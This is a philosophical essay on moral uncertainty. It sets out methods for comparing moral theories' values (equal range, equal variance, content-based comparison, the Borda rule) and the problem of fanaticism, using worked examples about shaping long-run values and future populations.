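Comparing the theories' own scores is hard because the size of those scores is partly a matter of convention. On a simple form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two. It follows that the step from nobody saved to one person saved is worth the same as the step from one to two. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 record this, but so do 0, 10 and 20, or 50, 57 and 64. In general, if the function CW represents a theory correctly, then so does

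CW′ = k × CW + c

for any number c and any positive number k. The theory settles how the differences between options compare with one another, but it does not settle k.

This does no harm with a single theory, but it undermines the average when there are several. Multiplying every common-sense score in the running example by ten gives open moral reflection 60, anti-suffering norms 20, wider concern −20 and maximising values −60. Someone certain of the common-sense view would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But the expected choiceworthiness of open reflection rises from 15 to 42, and that of spreading maximising values falls from 19 to −8.

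An average across theories therefore needs a further premise about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison. The ranking that put spreading maximising values first assumed that a point is worth the same in every column, and a modest change to that assumption alters the order. Multiplying the common-sense column by k, with the other two unchanged, gives spreading maximising values a score of 22 − 3k and open reflection a score of 12 + 3k. Open reflection leads once k exceeds about 1.7, and spreading maximising values is worse than doing nothing once k exceeds about 7.3.

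### Equal ranges and equal variances

One way to choose k is to look only at the pattern of each theory's scores. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This amounts to dividing each theory's scores by their range:

CW*ᵢ(a) = CWᵢ(a) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest scores that any option gets on theory i. Philosophers call this kind of rescaling normalisation. Lockhart compared his rule to an election, which counts every ballot equally however strongly the voters feel.

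MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. That means dividing by the standard deviation σᵢ, the square root of the variance:

CW*ᵢ(a) = (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Subtracting the mean μᵢ does not change the ranking, so the figures below omit that step to keep the option of doing nothing at 0. They use the same credences as before and count the five options equally. Each column has its own unit, so figures can be compared only within a column.

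| Intervention | Face value | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting open moral reflection | 15 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Spreading anti-suffering norms | 5 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Widening moral concern | 13 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading maximising values | 19 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

The project that ranked first when the scores were taken at face value now ranks last, below doing nothing. The scores range over 120 points on the total-welfare view, 90 on the suffering-focused view and only 12 on the common-sense view, so equalising the ranges makes one common-sense point worth ten total-welfare points. The standard deviations are about 41, 29 and 4, so equalising them instead gives nearly the same ratio. At face value, the project of spreading maximising values ranks first once the credence in the total-welfare view passes about 26%, if the other two views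 share the rest in the same proportion as before. When either the ranges or the standard deviations are equalised, that credence must reach about 60%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the common-sense scores were small. If somebody happened to pick a small unit, the rules have corrected an arbitrary choice. But the common-sense view may really attach less importance to what happens in the far future, in which case the rules have removed a morally relevant difference between the theories.

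Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule was also arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues answer that equal variance, unlike equal range, follows from the idea that theories with the same credence should have equal influence. A theory that gives every option the same score cannot influence a choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. If there are five options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, and the distance from that point to the nearest point with equal coordinates is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Equal distances therefore mean equal variances.

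They give a second argument, based on voting power. If we start from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided among the theories, and then slightly raise the credence in one of them, the choice will tend to become a little better by that theory's standards. Cotton-Barratt proved that equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this gain the same whichever theory gets the extra credence.

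Scaling theories to have equal ranges can give some of them far too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible act forces ten billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden and treats forbidden acts as almost equally bad. If the two theories have equal ranges over all possible acts, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Scaling the theories to have equal variance instead shrinks the absolutist scale, because so many of its scores are at the two extremes.

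Sepielli points out, though, that it is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree that a theory with more at stake should count for more where a true comparison exists. They recommend equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way.

### How the list of options affects the weights

Both rules can apply either to the options actually available or to every conceivable option. If they apply to the available options and there are only two, they make the difference between those options the same size for every theory. This has the odd effect that the stakes no longer matter, and the best option is simply the one ranked first by theories with the most total credence, as under My Favourite Option.

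As Tarsney notes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Lockhart's rule can lead someone to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse on every theory. Suppose three theories have a third of the credence each, and a funder considers three proposals in turn, each against the alternative of doing nothing. The first proposal scores 1, 1 and −10 on the three theories, the second 1, −10 and 1, and the third −10, 1 and 1. Since two theories favour each proposal and the rule scales the −10 to be no larger than the 1, the funder accepts all three. If the effects are additive, the total is −8 on every theory. Equalising variance instead gives the same result.

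MacAskill and colleagues say that their rule is a way of reaching a decision and doesn't claim to measure how the theories really compare, so it may use a different exchange rate for each decision. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the funder has still lost 8 points on every theory. The obvious precaution is to consider the three proposals together.

A further problem is that an option nobody wants can change the ranking of the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans. He receives four applications:

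| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine drug | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments, the fourth application, are worse than cash transfers on both theories, so Abdullah will not fund them. Suppose he divides his credence equally between the theories. Without the rat experiments, both theories would have a range of 10, and disease eradication would win with 1.2 against 1.0 for each of the other two applications. Including the rat experiments widens the all-species theory's range to 70. Cash transfers then win with 0.571 against 0.557 for disease eradication, so an application that Abdullah would never accept changes which application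 he funds. The same switch occurs under equal variance.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over undominated options, those for which no alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This removes the rat experiments from the calculation and restores disease eradication. In the running example, doing nothing is dominated because open reflection beats it on all three theories. Leaving it out changes neither the ranges nor the order under equal variance.

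The other fix is to measure the spread over all possible options, so that no single application affects the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the same worry can then arise about the set of "all possible" options, because the result should not depend on whether that set includes dominated ones. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use the available options, mainly because nobody can estimate how a theory's scores vary over all possible ones. They admit that removing one available option may then change which of the others ranks first, even if the removed option was a serious contender.

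Equal variance is similarly sensitive to how finely one divides the options. If a funder lists five versions of one campaign instead of one, that campaign's scores count five times in the variance. MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size, so that splitting an option divides its size among the parts and leaves the variance unchanged. This solves the formal problem, but somebody still has to decide the sizes. The table above gave each of the five options a fifth only because there were five of them.

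### Comparing theories by their content

Rules based on range or variance ignore what the theories are about. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. Suppose a world with 100 humans scores 100 on both, and adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 on the view that includes them. This scale seems natural because both views value humans identically. Equalizing the ranges would instead mean dividing the scores on the animal-inclusive view by five, so that the humans are worth only 20. Anyone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that people mattered a fifth as much as before, which is clearly wrong as an account of widening moral concern.

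Tarsney builds a method on this kind of shared content. He describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good and unsure whether beauty is good as well. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. Tarsney takes a unit of pleasure, the hedon, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. The expected value of an option O is then

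EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

If p is 0.6, an option with 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons gets 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, so it beats an option with 17 hedons and no beauty. The calculation uses neither range nor variance. It depends on Clara having no doubts about the value of pleasure, which is the same on both theories.

Two theories with nothing in common can sometimes be compared through a third. Suppose someone is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only knowledge matters, or both do. They can compare the first two theories using the rate at which the third trades pleasure against knowledge. Tarsney calls a set of theories linked by shared content a comparability class. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), he extends the idea to the assumptions behind a theory's values, including its account of what moral value is. If pleasure matters objectively on one theory,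 but on another only because people happen to care about it, we cannot assume that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both.

Often the shared content only narrows the range of possible comparisons. Tarsney considers a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of other people's interests. Compared with utilitarianism, it might double the value of helping the badly off, halve the value of helping everyone else, or do something in between. The rationale for the theory may determine which. If it adds a concern for fairness to the value of well-being, for example, then helping the badly off is worth more than utilitarians think. If nothing determines it, the badly off still count for between one and two times as much as under utilitarianism, which is precise enough for many choices.

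The suffering-focused view in the running example raises the same question on a larger scale. Suppose it gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness. This could mean that happiness matters a tenth as much as on the total-welfare view, or that suffering matters ten times as much. If the table's scores use the first reading, the second multiplies the view's whole column by ten. Spreading anti-suffering norms then comes first with 95, and spreading maximising values falls to −53. The view itself ranks the options the same way on both readings, so the funder has to ask what someone who holds it believes about suffering.

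MacAskill has also proposed a scale that does not depend on the theories. Carr explains it in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* by analogy with electric charge. An object has the same charge whether physicists measure it in coulombs or faradays. On this proposal, choiceworthiness likewise has a real magnitude, which a theory can get right or wrong. Two theories could then rank everything identically, including gambles, and still differ in how much is at stake.

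MacAskill and colleagues argue that such pairs of theories make sense. In one of their cases, a woman who gives her family's welfare extra weight comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that family ties never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she stands in a family relation to all humanity, so strangers matter more. Her choices would be the same either way, but disappointment would fit the first conclusion, and a new sense of connection would fit the second.

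On this approach, one can divide credence among low-stakes and high-stakes versions of each theory and take the average as usual. The result depends heavily on which scores are in doubt. Suppose a chooser thinks the common-sense scores in the running example may all be ten times too small. A credence of about 7% in that possibility is enough to put open reflection first. If the chooser instead suspects that the scores in the other two columns are ten times too large, the exchange rate in the doubtful case is the same, but open reflection needs a credence of about 44% to come first. If there is an independent scale, these are different hypotheses about morality and may well lead to different decisions; otherwise, the gap between 7% and 44% reflects only which columns the chooser held fixed.

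### The case against comparing at all

Sceptics think comparisons between theories are always or nearly always meaningless. James Hudson and Edward Gracely argued this in the early literature, and Gracely concluded that people should follow the theory they think most likely. John Broome has called the problem "devastating" for accounts of choice under moral uncertainty, and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

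Their most general argument concerns units. If a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, then k is arbitrary and there is no fact about how theories compare. Anyone who believes in such comparisons has to say that theories include something more, such as an account of why acts are wrong. The examples of animals and beauty make this fairly plausible, because in each case the content of the theories seems to settle the comparison.

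Other cases support the sceptics. Sepielli once suggested finding options on which two theories agree about the ratios of the differences in value, and treating the differences themselves as equal. This gives inconsistent results for utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the proposal treats saving one such person as equally valuable on both theories. Suppose prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Giving nine more years to someone aged 16 is then worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For someone aged 64, the gains are about 0.54 and 9, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

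Natural comparisons can also have extreme results. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness is worth the same as a unit of total happiness, then under MEC the chooser should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. MacAskill and colleagues do not accept this as evidence against the comparison. They compare the case to the first atomic test, before which the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The enormous stakes were no reason to think that the end of the world would be less bad.

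Tarsney's reply to the sceptics is more modest. He grants that some theories may be impossible to compare, and that classes of comparable theories may be few and small. But people face values they cannot compare even when they have no doubts about ethics, as when the duty to defend one's country conflicts with the duty to care for a sick relative. Nobody concludes from such conflicts that investors should stop calculating expected returns. Likewise, being unable to compare utilitarianism with Kant's ethics is no reason to stop comparing two kinds of utilitarianism.

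He tentatively suggests that the chooser first average within each comparability class and then, if the classes can't be compared, follow the one with the most credence. This is more sensible than following the most likely single theory, but it can be just as sensitive to small changes in credence. Suppose the total-welfare and suffering-focused views form one class, with a point worth the same on both. That class favours spreading maximising values, the common-sense view favours open reflection, and each has a credence of exactly 0.5. The smallest shift in credence between them would then determine which intervention the chooser picks.

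The sceptics seem to be right that no method of comparison works for every pair of theories. This matters especially for value-shaping, because the theories that disagree most about the long-run future tend to have the least content in common. But even a rough exchange rate may rule out some projects, so the chooser need not ignore every theory but one.

### Theories that only rank options

Some theories only rank options, so they have no differences in value to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is probably one of them. On his view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but the question of which gap is larger seems to have no answer. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options that rank below it minus the number that rank above it. The chooser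 multiplies each score by their credence in the theory and adds up the results for each option.

They illustrate the Borda rule with Julia, a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent and knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 34% in one that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. Under the Borda rule, she should order a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. Another advantage of the Borda rule is that raising the credence in a theory never reverses a ranking that the theory supports. This can happen with voting methods that always elect the option that beats every rival head to head, when there is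 one.

If all three theories in the running example supplied only rankings, open reflection would get 2.4, anti-suffering norms 0.6, wider concern −0.4, doing nothing −1.0 and maximising values −1.6. This is the same order as under equal range and equal variance, which suggests that maximising values came first when the numbers were taken at face value almost entirely because of the size of one number.

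The Borda rule is a poor choice for theories that specify how much better one option is than another. Suppose three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with equal credence in each. The second option is nearly the best on both theories, but the Borda rule gives all three the same score. When only some theories are limited to rankings, MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest using Borda scores for those theories alone, and rescaling those scores to have the same variance as the scores on the other theories. If the common-sense view is the only one limited to a ranking and the other two cannot be compared directly, open reflection scores 1.03, anti-suffering norms 0.55, wider concern 0.01 and maximising values −0.25.

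Carr objects to both uses of the rule. Reducing every theory to a ranking discards information that some theories treat as important, and giving evenly spaced numbers to a theory that only ranks options adds information that the theory lacks. Carr also doubts that a credible moral theory could supply only a ranking. Such a theory could imply that giving $4,999 to the Against Malaria Foundation is worse than giving $5,000, and that bombing a school is worse than either, but, absurdly, it could not imply that the bombing is much worse.

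Carr's alternative is to represent such theories with a range of possible scores, as one would give a range for the latitude of Chile. These theories have no exact score, so the range doesn't express uncertainty about one. This avoids inventing numbers, but it may settle very little. Suppose the common-sense view supplies only a ranking, the other two views are comparable at face value, and the chooser rejects an option only if some alternative does better on every admissible set of numbers. The chooser can then reject anti-suffering norms and doing nothing, because open reflection does better than both, but can't reject open reflection, wider concern or maximising values. Carr accepts that a theory with no information about how much better one option is than another would leave most choices open, and suspects that where this seems too permissive, the theory contains more than a ranking.

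### A safe future or a chance of the best one

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) applies several of these methods to a choice about the long-run future. It considers three utilitarian theories, each with a credence of one third. On the unbounded theory, value keeps growing in proportion to the amount of good or bad in the world. On a second theory, value has an upper limit but no lower one. A third theory has limits in both directions. The essay compares the best feasible future, which would make use of most of the reachable universe, with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any time, spread over little more than the solar system. With extinction fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the illustrative scores are:

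| Theory | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

A safety-focused option offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

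Taking the scores as they stand assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every theory. On that assumption, the safety-focused option averages about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333. Nearly all of that loss comes from the theory with no lower limit, on which a 10% chance of the worst future lowers the score by 1,000 points.

Equal range reverses the ranking, giving the upside-focused option 0.167 and the safety-focused option 0.137. The theory with no lower limit has scores spanning 10,001 points, while the other two theories' scores each span 2, so rescaling shrinks its penalty for the worst future to almost nothing.

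Forethought also compares the theories in pairs, by their content. The unbounded theory and the theory with only an upper limit treat bad things alike, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying all the unbounded theory's scores by 10,000. The two bounded theories treat good futures alike, so their scores stay as they are. The common-sense utopia is now worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the others, so the three roughly agree about a future of modest size. But the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on the other two. The safety-focused option averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667.

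Equalizing variance requires a probability distribution over all outcomes, which the table does not provide. Under the assumptions Forethought chose, the two options score almost the same, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Whether each of these methods favours caution or risk depends on the case. In the running example, equal range worked against the riskiest project because the theory with the largest numbers favoured it. Here the theory with the largest numbers is most opposed to the risk, so shrinking its scale helps the upside-focused option.

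Forethought rejects the methods that set the gap between two extreme outcomes equal across theories, including equal range, because they make a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best feasible future far better on an unbounded theory. If the gap between extinction and the best future must stay at 1, every smaller difference on that theory shrinks by the same factor. Somebody choosing between two ordinary projects would have to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its former weight, although nothing about those projects had changed.

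Something similar happens in the running example if a discovery about the universe raises only the total-welfare score of maximising values, from 100 to 1,000. Under equal range, wider moral concern then drops from 0.04 to −0.05 and from third place to last, though its own scores have not changed. Leaving out dominated options does not help, because spreading maximising values is not dominated. Equal variance over the five available options also puts wider moral concern below doing nothing. The version of equal variance that Forethought finds more plausible uses a fixed prior distribution over outcomes, so a single discovery does not automatically reset the scale, but somebody has to choose that distribution.

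Forethought calls intertheoretic comparisons "very thorny" and draws two limited conclusions. First, the choice of method matters a great deal, because plausible methods disagree about which option is best. Some are sensitive to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and others mainly to extremely bad ones. Second, under the most plausible methods (equal variance and comparison by content), the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one. In choices among futures that are all better than extinction, unbounded theories will therefore tend to have more influence than their credence alone would give them.

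## When a tiny credence with huge stakes decides the ranking

Because MEC sets no upper limit on the influence of a high-stakes theory, a theory that the chooser gives hardly any credence can decide the whole ranking if enough is at stake on it. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

Suppose one theory has credence p and puts option A ahead of option B by D points, while the other theories, averaged among themselves, put B ahead by M points. A then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if pD > (1 − p)M, or

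D > M × (1 − p) / p.

If M is 6 and p is one in a million, a D of six million is enough. For any p above zero, some D is large enough.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define this problem formally. They call a method k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking, overriding the original theories. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager. They prove that MEC is Pascalian. In their illustration, a firefighting robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores two rooms −1 and −2, and 1% in a theory of absolute duties that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes to the second room, even though the theory it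 has 99% credence in favours the first.

Fanaticism can also be empirical, arising even for someone with no moral doubts. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a choice between saving one life for certain and a lottery that will probably turn out worse but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. If the prize is big enough, the lottery has the higher expected value. The uncertainty in this case is about what will happen, and evidence can often reduce it. In the kind of fanaticism that concerns MEC, the chooser may know exactly what will happen and still be unsure how much it matters.

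Real cases often mix empirical and moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who opposes discrimination between species but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. After reading that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, she decides to devote nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving their suffering, though she is almost sure that this work is worthless. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that insects outnumber humans by 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. The figure of 10¹⁹ implies about nine, but Heiyau's reasoning still holds as long as her credence in insect sentience is well above one in a billion.) Her doubt is partly about biology, but someone who was certain that insects feel something, and thought it very unlikely that such faint experiences matter morally, could reach the same conclusion by the same calculation.

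### Why lasting value changes are exposed

The formula for a value change's score multiplies the stakes per period on a given theory by how long the change persists. Suppose a fringe theory gives a change a significance of 1, and a tenth of the change's duration is due to the project. If the change lasts 100 periods, the project scores 10 on that theory. If it lasts a million, the project scores 100,000, and a credence of 0.1% is enough to add 100 points to its average.

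Making a project's effects last longer raises its score in the same proportion on every theory that treats all periods alike, so it doesn't favour the fringe theory over those. But on some theories the score levels off. Suppose a change loses 4 points per period on a theory that discounts the future by 2% per period, and gains 4 per period on a theory with no time preference. The total loss on the discounting theory never exceeds 4/0.02 = 200, while the gain on the other theory keeps growing as the change lasts longer. If a point is worth the same on both theories, then under MEC someone with 99% credence in the discounting theory should support the change once it will last more than about 4,950 periods. If each period is a year, that is a short time by the standards of people who hope to influence the very long run.

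### A fourth theory and its mirror image

Suppose the chooser in the running example gives 1% credence to a fourth theory, on which the fate of animals and digital minds matters far more than anything else. On this theory, wider moral concern scores 10,000 and every other option scores 0. The other three credences are multiplied by 0.99 so that the total stays at 100%. The last column adds a fifth theory, explained below.

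| Intervention | Three theories | With the fourth theory at 1% | With the fourth and fifth theories at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening moral concern | 13 | 112.9 | 12.7 |
| Spreading maximising values | 19 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Protecting open moral reflection | 15 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
| Spreading anti-suffering norms | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the theories' values are taken at face value, wider concern now leads by 94 points. A credence of about 0.06% in the fourth theory would have been enough to put wider concern first, and hardly anyone can tell a credence of 0.06% from one of 0.01%. If the theories are given equal ranges, the fourth theory can add at most 0.01 to any option. Wider concern rises only from 0.04 to 0.05, and open reflection still leads with 0.35. It would then take a credence of about 24% in the fourth theory to put wider concern first.

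The fifth theory is the mirror image of the fourth. It treats widening the moral circle as a catastrophe, perhaps because doing so leads people to hand the future over to machines that feel nothing, and scores it −10,000. If the chooser gives each theory exactly 1% credence, the two cancel out and the original order returns. But each 0.1 percentage point of difference between them shifts the score of wider concern by 10 points. Wider concern comes first if the fourth theory gets 1.03% and the fifth 0.97%, but last, below doing nothing, if they get 0.93% and 1.07%. The ranking therefore depends on the difference between two credences that nobody can estimate nearly that precisely, and hardly at all on the three theories that the chooser takes seriously.

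Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that such theories need not be strange, so they can't all be dismissed as too strange to deserve any credence. If stakes are measured on an independent scale, as MacAskill proposes, every theory has amplified versions that differ from it only in having higher stakes. People usually choose between moral theories by their verdicts, explanations and simplicity, and an amplified theory matches the original on all of these. If a version of the common-sense view with stakes a thousand times higher gets 1% credence, instead of the fourth theory, open reflection leads with about 75, while spreading maximising values falls to −41. Someone who takes amplified theories seriously can therefore get almost any ranking by adjusting small credences that very few people have any opinion about.

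### Large populations and the total view

The most developed case of this kind comes from population ethics, the study of choices that affect who and how many people will exist. The Total View ranks populations by their total well-being, like the total-welfare view in the running example, and the Average View ranks them by the average. Derek Parfit showed that the Total View implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of very well-off people, there is a better one in which a much larger population have lives barely worth living. Later impossibility theorems showed that every way of avoiding this conclusion has other unwelcome results. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain, and ask what follows under MEC.

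They compare a population of 4 people with an average well-being of 50 and a population of 16 with an average of 25. The larger population is worse by 25 on the Average View and better by 200 on the Total View. Now let the larger population have n people instead of 16, and let the chooser have only 0.1% credence in the Total View. If the two scales are comparable at face value, the larger population has the higher expected value once

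0.001 × (25n − 200) > 0.999 × 25,

that is, once n exceeds 1,007. Greaves and Ord note that one could just as well multiply the Average View's numbers by a million. That raises the threshold to about a billion but doesn't remove it, because the loss on the Average View stays fixed while the gain on the Total View grows with every added person. A rule that recalculated the exchange rate for each pair of options, such as equal range over the available options, would remove the effect. Any fixed rate only delays it.

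Greaves and Ord find this pattern in three kinds of choice: adding one person, improving present lives while raising the risk of early human extinction, and making sacrifices now to found civilisations on other planets. In each case, for a wide range of rival theories and any nonzero credence in the Total View, MEC ranks the options as the Total View does if the populations are large enough. They say the Total View then "overpowers" its rivals, though the winner may be a similar theory on which a life adds value only if its well-being is above some critical level. Their rough calculations make it at least very plausible that real future populations are large enough for this.

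The theories sometimes agree. Living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the average across all of history, and the Average View may also favour human survival. Theories other than the Total View can also have enormous stakes. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* points out that most rival theories, including the Average View and pure egalitarianism, also allow outcomes to be good without limit. A suffering-focused view that simply adds up suffering grows with population just as the Total View does. A large future therefore reduces the influence of theories whose scores don't grow with population, including many versions of common sense, without settling which values to spread in it.

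Greaves and Ord have some sympathy for readers who take these results as a reason to reject MEC. One result is that MEC requires even people who are almost certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false to act on a version of it in practice.

### Infinite stakes and values that cannot be compared

Some theories seem to have no upper limit on their stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which strongly favours the lie, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If that means lying is infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of the lie is minus infinity, and it still would be if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

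Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem in 2006, suggested either accepting the result or denying that anyone should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. Zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, and it is easy to imagine such evidence, for instance if all one's intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. Even an infinitesimal credence looks overconfident when philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, at least on some readings, held views of this kind. Accepting the result is often impossible because MEC doesn't produce one. Doug, for example, should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad and some chance of being infinitely good, so its average is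 undefined and MEC can't rank the options.

The same happens with value changes. One absolutist theory forbids all manipulation of people, and any large campaign has some chance of involving manipulation. Another forbids ever abandoning helpless creatures, which rules out doing nothing.

Replacing the usual infinity with a number ω from the surreal number system makes the averages defined again, because half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω = 0. But as Baker explains, any ordinary fraction of ω is larger than every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still decide everything. A related rule chooses the option whose probability of an infinitely good result most exceeds its probability of an infinitely bad one. This repeats the problem of the mirror theories, and Baker gives a case in which it goes badly wrong. Two options each offer a tiny chance of infinite good, an even tinier chance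 of infinite bad, and near-certain suffering on an enormous scale. The rule requires choosing one of them over a third option that guarantees a finite but astronomical amount of whatever is best.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite values cause the same trouble in ordinary decision theory, where no fully satisfactory solution exists either, and that whatever works there will probably work here. They add two suggestions about scale. One is to treat absolutist theories as mere rankings and score them with the Borda rule, so that they can't dominate. The other is that "lying is infinitely worse than letting people die" can mean either that lying is infinitely worse than utilitarians think, or that lying is about as bad as they think and lives matter infinitesimally. On the second reading, utilitarianism is the theory with the infinitely higher stakes. With their numbers, under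 MEC Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism on the second reading is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This is the intuitive answer, but it comes from weighing one infinity against another, and the choice again depends on the ratio of two credences that few people could state.

A different kind of theory threatens MEC by holding that some values cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues call incomparability mild if it arises only in some choices, such as whether to become an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher. On a radical view, two kinds of value can never be traded against each other. Suppose somebody has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. They can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. A natural rule is to rank one option above another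 only if it does better on every way of filling in the missing numbers. But one way of filling them in gives preventing the headache a trillion points and saving the hundred lives one point. Weighted by the 0.01% credence, this favours preventing the headache by about 100 million points, while utilitarianism favours saving the lives by only about a million, so the tiny credence prevents the rule from ranking the options.

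The reply is that there are no grounds for putting a theory with so little internal comparability on the same scale as utilitarianism, so the two should get equal variance. Then, even with the numbers that most favour the headache, the theory's gap in favour of the headache is only as large as utilitarianism's gap in favour of the lives, and the credences of 99.99% and 0.01% decide the ranking. Tarsney objects that utilitarianism and a theory that adds incomparable aesthetic value should surely assign pleasure the same value. MacAskill and colleagues are not wholly convinced, but suggest that one could instead give the two incomparable values equal variance within the theory.

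This matters particularly for interventions that widen moral concern. On some views, no amount of animal welfare can be compared with the worth of a human culture, so a change that gains one at the expense of the other cannot be ranked. Normalizing to equal variance produces a ranking, but only by using an exchange rate that holders of these views explicitly reject.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

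Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why even a single moral theory has no comfortable answer to this problem. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

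Any way of evaluating such prospects must be reckless, timid or intransitive. On a reckless theory, any chance of a prize, however tiny, beats any sure thing if the prize is large enough, even though it is finite. On a timid theory, a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize. An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. MEC is reckless if scores are unbounded and timid if they are bounded.

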